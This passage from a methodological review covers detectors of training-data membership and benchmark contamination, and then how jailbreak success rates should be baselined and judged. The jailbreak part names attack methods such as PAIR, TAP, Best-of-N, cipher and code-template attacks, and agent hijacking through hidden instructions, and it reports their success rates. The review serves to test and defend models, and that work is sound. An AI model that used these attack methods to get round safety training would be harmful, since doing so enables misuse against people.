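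A model's internal states also carry information about a text's topic and style, so a classifier trained on labelled examples could learn to recognise those instead of membership. When Makhija and colleagues switched to a version of MIMIR's GitHub texts with a stricter limit on overlap with the training data, the AUC for the same Pythia model rose from 73% to 84%. They attribute this to a clearer boundary between seen and unseen text. But the stricter limit removes more documents only from the non-members, which could help a blind classifier just as much. Testing the same features from a model trained on neither group would help to show whether the classifier detects membership or differences between the texts.

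### A test set from one shuffled pile

Wang and colleagues avoid these problems in CheckMIABench by taking both groups from the training data. Developers usually cut their training text into pieces, shuffle them, and feed them to the model in the shuffled order. If the developer saved a snapshot partway through training, the pieces used before that point are members for the snapshot and the later ones are non-members. The shuffle decided which pieces came first, so the two groups should differ only by chance.

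For the Pythia models, they used the snapshot at step 97,000. They drew members from the steps before it and non-members from the next 1,500 steps, after which the training data began to repeat. They trained blind classifiers on 4,000 texts of each kind and tested them on 1,000 of each. The best AUCs were between 49.0% and 50.5%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the classifiers did not separate members from non-members measurably better than chance.

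Six published detectors did no better: loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++, ReCaLL and MoPe, which makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how the loss responds. On five sizes of Pythia from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all 30 AUCs were between 48.7% and 51.3%. Five of the detectors were also tested on OLMo-7B, where ReCaLL had the highest AUC, 52.1%. That is 1.6 standard errors above chance, which is not unusual for the highest of five results.

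The highest TPR at a 1% FPR was the 2.5% mentioned in the last section, which MoPe achieved on the smallest model. Wang and colleagues describe it as 2.5 times the random baseline. A useless detector would catch that many members, 25 out of 1,000, about 0.8% of the time. But across 30 independent results from useless detectors, the chance that at least one would do so well is about 22%. The true chance is probably somewhat lower, because many of the results are related through their use of the same texts.

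MoPe also had an AUC of 48.7% in the same test, slightly worse than guessing. A real signal should have grown with model size, because larger models generally memorise more of the same training data, but MoPe caught 15, 14, 15 and 6 members on the four larger models.

These results are weaker evidence against tests that pool many texts. With standard errors of 1.3 points, a true AUC of 53% is hard to rule out for some of these detectors, and that can be enough for a pooled test, as in the earlier example with 1,000 texts of each kind. CheckMIABench is also a difficult case because the models had seen nearly every text only once, while a popular benchmark may appear on dozens of web pages.

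### Stronger detectors and what they cost

Failure of the cheap detectors does not prove that models keep no trace of their training texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tested a much more expensive method called the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. It requires many reference models that resemble the target. About half of them train on a given text $x$ and the rest do not, which gives two distributions of the loss on $x$. The score compares how well the target's own loss fits each one:

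$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(\text{Loss}(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\text{Loss}(x))}$$

Suppose the loss on a text averages 2.90 in models that trained on it and 3.00 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. If the target model's loss is 2.85, its LiRA score is about 2.7, meaning that this loss is 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it did not. LiRA compares the target's loss only with other models' losses on the same text, so a text doesn't get a high score just because it is easy to predict.

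Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for most attacks. They chose members and non-members at random from one collection, so the two groups were properly matched. When the target had a typical amount of training data and saw each text once, the results were:

| Target's parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 59.2% |
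| 85 million | 69.9% |
| 302 million | 68.9% |
| 489 million | 54.7% |
| 604 million | 65.4% |
| 1,018 million | 55.3% |

These results are clearly better than guessing, but still weak. They don't change steadily with model size, partly because the larger models also had more training data. When Hayes and colleagues kept the training data the same, the larger models were easier to attack.

Repetition made detection easier. Detection AUC was 62.0% for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on all its texts, and 74.4% when it was trained twice on half of them. For a 140-million-parameter model, AUC rose from 57.3% after one pass through the data to 79.7% after ten. The ordering test described earlier also worked best on repeated text. Texts used late in training also tended to be easier to identify than those used early.

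Most auditors cannot afford LiRA. Testing a released model with 8 billion parameters in the same way would mean pretraining 128 similar models on data that resembles the developer's. Auditors can get a weaker result with fewer reference models. On a 140-million-parameter model, a related method called RMIA reached an AUC of 64.3% with four reference models, while LiRA reached 67.8% with many more. But even four pretraining runs would cost far more than most audits could justify.

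A detector with a good average score can also be unreliable on individual texts. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of one model on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set their order. LiRA's AUC stayed at about 75% across the copies. But at a 2% FPR, its verdicts on 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, because it flagged each of those texts in about half of the copies. An auditor sees only one copy, so cannot tell which flags would recur in another training run. Jebreel and Sánchez, who studied LiRA on other kinds of model, similarly conclude that it is better for ranking texts by risk than for picking out a few as certain members.

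Scores that take little compute fail on single texts, and the compute-heavy alternative gives only moderate evidence. The remaining methods pool results from a whole benchmark, and an auditor would be most likely to use these.

### Audits of real benchmarks

Zarzecki and colleagues tried three of those methods on 25 models: four Pythia models, three instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, seven models specialised in medicine and 11 in Polish. The developers' documentation showed which datasets each model had trained on. The methods made 335 decisions, of which 201 (60%) were correct.

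LLM Dataset Inference needs unseen text for comparison. For a benchmark, the obvious choice is to treat the training split as the suspect set and the test split as the unseen text. This led to the OLMo 2 false alarms on MMLU and DROP described in the last section. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two splits of a benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction. If the training questions are a little easier to predict, any model will appear to have been trained on them.

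The method correctly flagged the training split of GSM8K, which OLMo 2 had trained on. But it flagged every training split and no test split for all three models, and it could have produced those results without using the models at all. The correct results on GSM8K are therefore weak evidence that it detected any training.

The Polish models provide a useful control. One of the datasets holds examples for alignment, a late stage of training that adjusts a model's behaviour to people's preferences. LLM Dataset Inference flagged that dataset's training split for all 11 models, including five base models that had not yet been aligned. By the paper's labels, eight of the 11 flags were wrong.

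Outside the Pile, a flag on a training split was no evidence that the model had seen it. The method flagged 11 of the 32 training splits that the models had trained on and 14 of the 24 that they had not. The 56 results are not independent, because the same few datasets recur across related models, and all 14 false alarms come from MMLU, DROP and the Polish alignment data.

CoDeC, which checks whether an extra example from a dataset lowers the model's confidence, gave nearly equal scores to the Pile's training split, which the Pythia models trained on, and its test split, which they did not. For web pages from the Common Crawl part of the Pile, the training texts scored between 86% and 88% and the test texts between 84% and 86%. All 32 scores on the four parts of the Pile tested were above the 80% warning level, so CoDeC wrongly flagged every test split as contaminated.

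This is partly a mismatch between the method and the task, since Zawalski and colleagues do not claim that CoDeC can tell one split from another. But the OLMo 2 results are also poor evidence of exposure to a benchmark as a whole. On the GSM8K training split, the scores were 86%, 56% and 17% for the models with 1 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, although all three had trained on it. The 17% score is in the range that Zawalski and colleagues found for most unseen datasets.

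Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because a benchmark contains too little text to train the generator that writes its comparison endings. With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, classifiers without access to the tested model's scores could tell real from generated endings with an AUC of 79% to 90%, and adding those scores made almost no difference. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases. It missed all 16 training splits and raised four false alarms, all on unseen posts from the forum Hacker News.

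To find out whether the method or the amount of data caused the failures, Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with generated text that the method's developers had released. The developers had trained their generator on nearly all the text in each part of the Pile. The blind AUCs fell to between 51% and 57%, and the method was right in 23 of 32 cases. It detected seven of the 16 training splits and raised no false alarms. All of the improvement came from Hacker News and Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. On the other two parts of the Pile, the method still detected no training. More data helped, but few benchmarks contain that much text.

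### A detector that always gives the same answer

A 60% success rate can be worse than that of always answering "not trained on", which is right whenever the model has not seen the data. In the OLMo 2 audit, the models had trained on only one of the six splits, so this constant answer would be right in 15 of 18 cases. All three detectors did worse, with reported scores of 12 for LLM Dataset Inference, 13 for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and 9 for CoDeC.

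The comparison is slightly unfair to Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, because its score counts three tests as errors when it could not run them on the small GSM8K test split. In the 15 tests that ran, it was right 13 times, and the constant answer would have been right 12 times. Its extra correct answer was on the GSM8K training split for the largest model, with a p-value of 0.06. With the original cut-off of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the method would have missed that contamination and tied with the constant answer.

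The same comparison is possible for all 335 decisions, by working out from the paper's labels how many were cases of unseen data:

| Method | Decisions | Correct | Correct if always "not trained on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 144 | 105 | 96 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 47 | 25 | 28 |
| CoDeC | 144 | 71 | 96 |
| Total | 335 | 201 | 220 |

LLM Dataset Inference is the only detector that does better than always giving the same answer, and it does so because of its results on the Pile, where its comparison text was valid. The total is harsh on CoDeC because it counts inconclusive scores as errors and includes many comparisons between splits.

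The constant answer never finds any contamination, and it does well because unseen data made up about two-thirds of the cases. The two error rates are more informative. Across all its tests, LLM Dataset Inference flagged 48% of the splits that models had trained on and 15% of those they had not. At those rates, if a model had trained on one in ten of the datasets an auditor checked, only about 27% of the flags would be right.

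### What an auditor can still claim

The best evidence comes from tests on the Pile, where the comparison text is sound by design because the test split is a random sample of the same text. LLM Dataset Inference flagged 12 of 16 training splits and none of the 16 test splits. With so few tests, the false positive rate could still be as high as 17%, or higher if results for the four model sizes tend to agree. The method also missed the Common Crawl text on every model, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, even under good conditions.

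A benchmark's author can create the same conditions by removing duplicates, choosing some questions at random and keeping them private. If a detector later rates the published questions as more familiar to a model than the private ones, the difference can't be due to age, style or difficulty, except by chance. The ordering test and the random string described earlier also provide their own comparisons. For a benchmark whose author did none of this, an auditor can train a blind classifier to distinguish the benchmark from the comparison text. If the classifier succeeds, the comparison is unsound. If it fails, the most obvious objection to the comparison is removed, though a subtler difference may remain, as the captions in LAION-MI show.

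To test a new detector, researchers need models whose training data came from a random split. Das and colleagues recommend models trained on the Pile or on DataComp-LM, a much larger public collection whose smaller pools are random samples of the whole. Developers usually filter a pool before training on it, so researchers have to apply the same filter to the non-members (texts not used in training).

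When no sound comparison text exists, an auditor can compare models instead. Let $d$ be the difference between a model's average score on the benchmark and its average score on the comparison text. For a suspect model $A$ and a similar model $B$, the auditor calculates

$$d_A-d_B$$

Both models are tested on the same texts, so differences in the texts' age or difficulty should affect both models' scores and largely cancel out. The comparison is most convincing if $B$ finished training before the benchmark existed. The cancellation is only approximate, because a more capable model's scores may respond differently to hard questions, and CoDeC's scores on GSM8K fell steeply with model size. The models should therefore be similar in size and training, and it is better to compare against several models than one.

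Zarzecki and colleagues compared three families of industry models, Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the GSM8K training split for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 but not for Gemma 3, which also had consistently lower CoDeC scores. The texts were the same for all three families, so the difference must come from the models. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on that split.

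The inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because LLM Dataset Inference missed about half of the splits that models had trained on, and CoDeC gave a very low score to an OLMo 2 model that had trained on GSM8K. A positive result for the other families would not imply wrongdoing, since developers may freely train on a training split. Zarzecki and colleagues consider open records of the training data more reliable than any test they tried for supporting a claim that a model has not seen a benchmark at all.

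## Against which baselines should a jailbreak success rate be compared?

Jailbreak testers can produce most of the comparisons they need by sending the same model more prompts, whereas contamination auditors often have no sound comparison text. But researchers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities, and comparing two of these can be meaningless.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a jailbreak's attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that the attack makes a model comply with a harmful request drawn from some population of requests. To define that probability, the tester must state what counts as success, which population the requests come from, and what conditions the attacker works under, such as access to the model and decoding settings. The tester must also state how several attempts at one request combine into a single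 verdict.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial that measures survival after two years for a new drug and after three years for the standard one. A higher survival rate for the new drug wouldn't show that it is better, and adding patients wouldn't help, because the two rates measure different things.

Jailbreak papers make a similar mistake when they mix two ways of combining attempts. The one-shot success rate counts a single response to each request. The best-of-K success rate counts a request as a success if at least one of K responses succeeds. In the notation used earlier,

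$$\text{one-shot} = \Pr\big[J(L(\tau(P));P)=1\big]$$

$$\text{best-of-}K = \Pr\Big[\max_{1\le k\le K} J(L(\tau_k(P));P)=1\Big]$$

where $\tau_k$ is what the attack does to the request on attempt $k$. Both rates are shares of requests, not of attempts. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests ten times and succeeds exactly once on 60 of them, the best-of-10 rate is 60%, although only 6% of the attempts worked.

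### How repetition raises the rate

Suppose that each response to a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One response fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

which grows quickly even when $p$ is small:

| Chance per response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 392 responses |
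|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | 100% |

The last column matches a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. In that comparison, researchers tested their own attack, generation exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and samples responses under many decoding settings. They reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for greedy coordinate gradient, the search method described earlier.

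Generation exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. Greedy coordinate gradient took 500 steps to improve a string added to each request, but the researchers then sampled only one response. Generation exploitation's 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while greedy coordinate gradient's 31% is a one-shot rate, so we can't tell from these figures which attack is stronger. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest sampling one response for each of 392 of the 500 strings from the search and counting a success if any of them works.

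They also tested whether decoding settings mattered by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the same model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost no chance a small one, which becomes a large chance over 49 attempts.

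A tester can't calculate a best-of-K rate from the average one-shot rate. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the one-shot rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 20%. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

A tester who has kept the individual results can do better. If $c$ of $n$ responses to a request succeeded, a random selection of $K$ of them contains at least one success with probability

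$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses to a request are successful jailbreaks, the estimated probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $1 - \binom{n-c}{K}/\binom{n}{K}$, for any $K$ up to $n$. The average over all requests estimates the best-of-$K$ rate. For a request with 2 successes in 50 responses, the formula gives 4% for one attempt and 36% for ten. It suits attacks that repeat the same procedure each time, but not attacks that adapt to earlier refusals.

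To estimate the rate for more attempts than they made, testers must make an assumption about how $p$ varies between requests. SABER, a method described by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), fits a Beta distribution to these probabilities and can predict a best-of-1,000 rate from 100 samples. Such predictions depend heavily on requests that seldom succeed. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per response will most likely fail in all of 100 attempts, but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

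### The plain request, asked once

The easiest baseline to run is the plain request, sent once. *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines a jailbreak as starting from a request that the model would normally refuse, but some test sets contain many requests that models answer without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of 17 attacks in which the plain requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, partly because many of them were not really harmful. An attack with a 60% success rate on that test set might have added as little as 8 percentage points.

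An attack can even make a model less likely to comply. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack that teaches a model a substitution cipher and then sends the request in that cipher. They varied how many of the 26 letters the cipher changed and how many teaching examples the attack included. On Mistral-7B, the most successful setting had an ASR of 81% but changed no letters, and no setting that changed any letters exceeded 28%. The best settings on the two other models also changed no letters.

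The 81% is therefore close to a plain-request rate, although the prompt still included an explanation and an example of the "cipher". Without the plain request as a baseline, a reader could take the 81% as evidence that ciphers defeat the model's safety training. In these results, the cipher mostly seems to have prevented a small model from giving a harmful answer it would otherwise have given.

### The plain request, asked K times

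An attack that gets 50 attempts at each request will look better than a plain request sent once, even if the attack contributes nothing. The repeated-sampling baseline removes this advantage by sending the plain request 50 times as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat with the 160 requests from the study of 17 attacks. They sampled 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The original study, which allowed about 50 attempts, reported success rates of 88% for the best attack on this model and below 60% for most of the others. Repeating the request therefore did almost as well as the best attack, and apparently better than most.

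The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges. The 95% Wilson interval for 83% of 160 requests is fairly wide (76% to 88%). But the result is strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate without this baseline.

Llama 2 is from 2023, so these figures may not hold for current models. A current model might refuse the same request 50 times out of 50, in which case repetition would explain none of an attack's success. A tester has to run the baseline to find out, and it needs no more responses than the attack does. Even 50 refusals in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 6% per response, by the formula given earlier for trigger sweeps.

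The baseline should use the same decoding settings as the attack. If an attacker could choose the temperature, the tester should try several and report the one at which the plain request succeeds most often. If the interface fixes the temperature, the tester should use that temperature.

Repeating a prompt can be useful even at temperature zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts to two models ten times at temperature zero through a commercial interface. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester therefore can't assume that one response represents all the responses a model would give to a prompt, although differences in wording don't necessarily mean that a refusal would turn into compliance.

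### Random changes and older attacks on an equal budget

A stronger baseline, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to the request's characters before each attempt. It controls for the possibility that any variety in the wording will eventually get past the model's refusals. If an elaborate attack does no better than Best-of-N with the same number of attempts, there is no evidence that its elaborate parts help.

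An older attack is also a useful baseline, provided that both attacks have the same budget. Budgets are hard to compare when one attack uses a fixed template and another uses a second language model to rewrite its prompts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures the budget in target calls, meaning responses from the model under attack. Every attack needs these, testers can count them exactly, and real attackers may have few of them because providers limit usage and suspend accounts. Refusals, practice runs and each response in a batch all count towards the budget.

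He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models, using 200 harmful requests and up to 100 target calls per request. Three of the attacks work through a short list of fixed templates, one is Best-of-N, and the other seven use a second language model or an automated search to develop prompts. The table shows six of the attacks:

| Attack | Type | Maximum calls | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Average of five models |
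|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Model rewrites the request and places it in a scenario | 100 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| CodeAttack | Fixed templates that resemble code | 8 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| CipherChat | Fixed encodings | 5 | 84.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% |
| Best-of-N | Random changes | 100 | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| TAP | Model searches a tree of prompts | 100 | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
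| PAIR | Model refines one prompt | 100 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% |

On average, Best-of-N did better than every attack that develops its prompts automatically except ReNeLLM. Two sets of fixed templates did better still with no more than eight calls. These results count against the idea that complicated attacks are generally stronger, but they depend on the target. On GPT-4o, TAP and PAIR both did much better than Best-of-N. The separate language model that wrote their prompts also had only 7 billion parameters, and a more capable one might have done better.

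The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of calls allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%, but after 100 calls Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. With a sample of 200 requests, TAP's early lead is clear. The later reversal is less certain because Newcombe's unpaired interval for the 4.5-point difference runs from about −0.3 to 9.6 points, so it is safer to say that Best-of-N caught up. He et al. recommend plotting the success rate at every budget, which avoids choosing a single budget that may favour a particular attack.

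The target models ran at temperature zero, so Best-of-N's gains should come mainly from the changes to the wording rather than from lucky sampling. But the experiment therefore can't show how the attacks compare with sending the plain request 100 times under ordinary settings. None of the 11 attacks is the plain request, so the experiment ranks the attacks against each other but doesn't show how much any of them adds over it.

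Attacks that make the same number of target calls can also require different amounts of other work. In a later test with 20 target calls per request, TAP averaged about 50 calls to its attacking model per request, and ReNeLLM averaged about 19. Best-of-N and the fixed templates made none, although somebody had to write the templates. He and colleagues therefore report the attacker's calls separately. Adding them to the target calls would hide a tradeoff, because an attacker who fears losing an account may spend more on computation to send fewer prompts.

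### Variation over an attack's settings

Most attacks have settings that someone has to choose, and papers often report only the most successful combination. Maple and colleagues propose two figures to report alongside it. The first, the Variant Sensitivity Measure, is the gap between the best setting and the average one, as a share of the best:

$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

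The second is union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. They calculated both for the cipher attack and for PAIR, each on 100 requests. For PAIR, they combined three sets of instructions for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds of refinement:

| Attack and target | Settings | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
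| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Cipher on Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Cipher on Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Cipher on Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The mean shows that someone who picked a setting without testing it would usually do much worse than the headline figure. But the mean depends on which settings the tester includes. Most of the cipher settings never worked on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, and adding more like them would push the VSM towards 1 without changing the attack. The VSM is informative only if the tester includes settings that an attacker might plausibly use.

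Union coverage has a more serious problem because it is also a best-of-K rate. Trying 36 settings gives the attack 36 chances at each request, so coverage would probably exceed the best single rate even if all the settings were identical. Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings succeed on different requests, but they did not compare the union with repeated attempts at one setting.

Their PAIR results show why that control matters. With one round of refinement on Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and on 48% between them. Three independent attempts with those success rates, at requests that were all equally difficult, would succeed on

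$$1-0.81\times0.83\times0.76\approx 49\%$$

The union is therefore about what luck alone could produce. But real requests vary in difficulty, which would make luck less effective, so the different instructions may still suit different requests. Running the best set of instructions three times on each request would help to settle the question, because if this also reached 48%, the variety would have added nothing.

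The best setting's score partly reflects luck, as does the top string's score in a trigger sweep, so a tester should measure that setting again on new requests.

### Requiring the attack to work every time

A best-of-$K$ rate counts an attack as successful if it works at least once in $K$ attempts. Xu and colleagues point out that an attack can have a high ASR and still not reproduce consistently, which a single rate does not show. Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm propose counting a success only if all $k$ verdicts on an attack prompt are "harmful". If each verdict is independently harmful with probability $p$, the prompt meets this criterion with probability $p^k$. A prompt that succeeds on 90% of attempts would meet it only 35% of the time for $k = 10$, while its best-of-10 rate would be nearly 100%.

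They tested this rule, which they call CAS-eval, with four attacks on five models. The paper's summary reports drops of up to 30 points. In the detailed results, requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered ASRs by 12 to 24 points. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR first, TAP second and Best-of-N third.

The drops in success rate under CAS-eval came from a judge that gave different verdicts when asked again. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten verdicts instead of one made no difference. CAS-eval therefore mostly measured the judge's inconsistency, and the experiment doesn't show that many jailbreaks work only by luck. The amount of data is also unclear, since the paper mentions a 10-prompt evaluation set in one place and 1,000 prompts in another.

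To measure whether an attack itself is reliable, a tester should send the attack prompt $k$ times, have a consistent judge score each response once, and count the requests for which all $k$ responses succeeded. Monteuuis and colleagues use a similar rule when developing attacks, keeping a prompt only if it works several times in a row. When they raised the requirement from one success to ten, the share of prompts that later passed all ten checks rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

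### The same attack on a reference model

An attack success rate of 40% could mean that the model is weak or that the attack is strong. Running the same attack on other models, with the same requests, budget and judge, helps to distinguish these explanations. If most comparable models score about 40%, the attack is probably strong, but if they score 5%, the tested model is unusually vulnerable to it.

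The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, makes comparisons of this kind. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's announcement of the 2025 evaluation, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. The US models in the evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4.

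A gap of 86 points is far too large to be explained by the choice of requests. But the announcement gives no compliance rates for the same requests without the jailbreak, so it does not show how much of the gap the jailbreak caused. DeepSeek's model might have complied with many of them anyway. CAISI's result is good evidence that the model was easier to misuse with this technique than the comparison models were, but weaker evidence about why.

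A single attack can also give a misleading ranking of models. In their 20-call test, He and colleagues ran four existing attacks on three newer models, with 100 requests and GPT-4o as the judge:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |

Gemini looks the most resistant of the three models under TAP and by far the least resistant under ReNeLLM. The success rates of the most successful attack on each model are much closer together, at 50%, 54% and 43%. An attack's success rate on older models is also a poor guide to its success rate on newer ones. CodeAttack averaged more than 90% in the main experiment but reached only 11% on two of these models, although the exact difference is uncertain because the judge and requests also changed.

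CAISI now tests models with several jailbreaks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, with US models. Testers sent each model 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, both with and without a jailbreak. In both conditions, it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

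Including the plain request showed that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's responses less detailed, as measured by how many relevant keywords they contained. An attacker might therefore have got more detail by asking plainly. The jailbreak rate alone would not have shown this difference.

The result for the best of 30 jailbreaks is the success rate of a single jailbreak applied to every request. The share of requests that at least one of the 30 could break would usually be higher. Luck may also inflate the best result. If all 30 jailbreaks really worked on 10% of requests and their results were independent, the best would typically succeed on 7 of the 30 requests, or 23%. CAISI guards against this in its tests of agent hijacking, where attackers hide instructions in material such as emails that the model reads while doing a task, by selecting the best attack on a separate development set. It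 does not describe a separate set for the jailbreak tests.

CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters and other added safeguards, but tested the open-weight models without such additions. This is a fair comparison of what people would be using if they ran the open-weight models themselves. It doesn't show which model has the better safety training, because a filter may have stopped some of the attacks on the US models.

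The choice of reference models can also bias the comparison. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it committed to its benchmarks in advance and used a stated rule to choose a US model for comparing costs. The rule excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Jailbreak testers could also choose their reference models by a stated rule, before they see any success rates.

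### Which estimate suits which question

To estimate the worst case, a tester needs a best-of-K rate for the strongest attacks available, with $K$ set to the number of attempts a determined attacker could make. This assumes that the attacker can recognise a successful response among the failures. The assumption may often be reasonable, because when Chouldechova and colleagues replicated generation exploitation, using a separate scoring model instead of the final judge to choose the response lowered the success rate only modestly.

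Even a high best-of-K rate is only a lower bound, because somebody may invent a better attack. Attacks that adapt to the model give a tighter bound than a fixed list of public ones. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but CAISI found that it withstood fewer rounds of automated attack development than the US models did. CAISI also notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals. For such a model, a jailbreak rate measures only how easily someone could misuse it through prompts.

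For typical misuse, the one-shot rate is usually more informative if the test requests resemble what people send. If users send a service 10,000 harmful requests a month and try each of them once, a one-shot rate of 2% means about 200 harmful responses. A best-of-100 rate is a poor basis for estimating that number. The one-shot rate also suits cases where an attacker needs the same prompt to keep working, for example to produce scam messages automatically.

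The choice of requests matters even more when a tester compares types of misuse. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests were easier. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests are representative of real use.

Which model appears safer can depend on the number of attempts at each request. Suppose that model A always complies with 10% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt. With one attempt, the success rate is 10% for A and 2% for B. With 50 attempts, it is still 10% for A but 64% for B. A tester should therefore report the success rate for several numbers of attempts and say which is closest to the intended use.

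## How far can the judge and the test prompts distort a success rate?

The baselines in the last section help only if the judge counts successes correctly and the test prompts are requests a model should refuse. Two models tested with the same attack, budget and judge can still get misleading scores if the judge makes different mistakes on each.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of a model's responses are real successes for the attacker. The judge flags some of these correctly, at its true positive rate (TPR), and flags some of the failures by mistake, at its false positive rate (FPR). The measured attack success rate (ASR) will on average be

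$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, A and B, that both have a true success rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the measured rates are 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B.

The judge's error rates follow from these numbers. When half of the responses are successes, the measured rate is the average of TPR and FPR, and the accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. For model A, TPR and FPR add up to 0.92 and differ by 0.60, so the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR is 0.16. For model B, they add up to 1.20 and also differ by 0.60, so the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30. The judge misses more of A's successes and wrongly flags more of B's failures, so B's measured success rate is 14 points higher even though the two models are equally vulnerable.

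The direction of the error depends on the true rate. The measured rate is too high when $\alpha$ is below

$$\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR}+(1-\text{TPR})}$$

and too low when $\alpha$ is above it. This crossover is at 40% for model A and 75% for model B. False positives therefore matter most for well-defended models.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the first formula for the true rate:

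$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for model B, which both equal 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled, and those estimates have sampling error too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the variance of the corrected rate:

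$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+(1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

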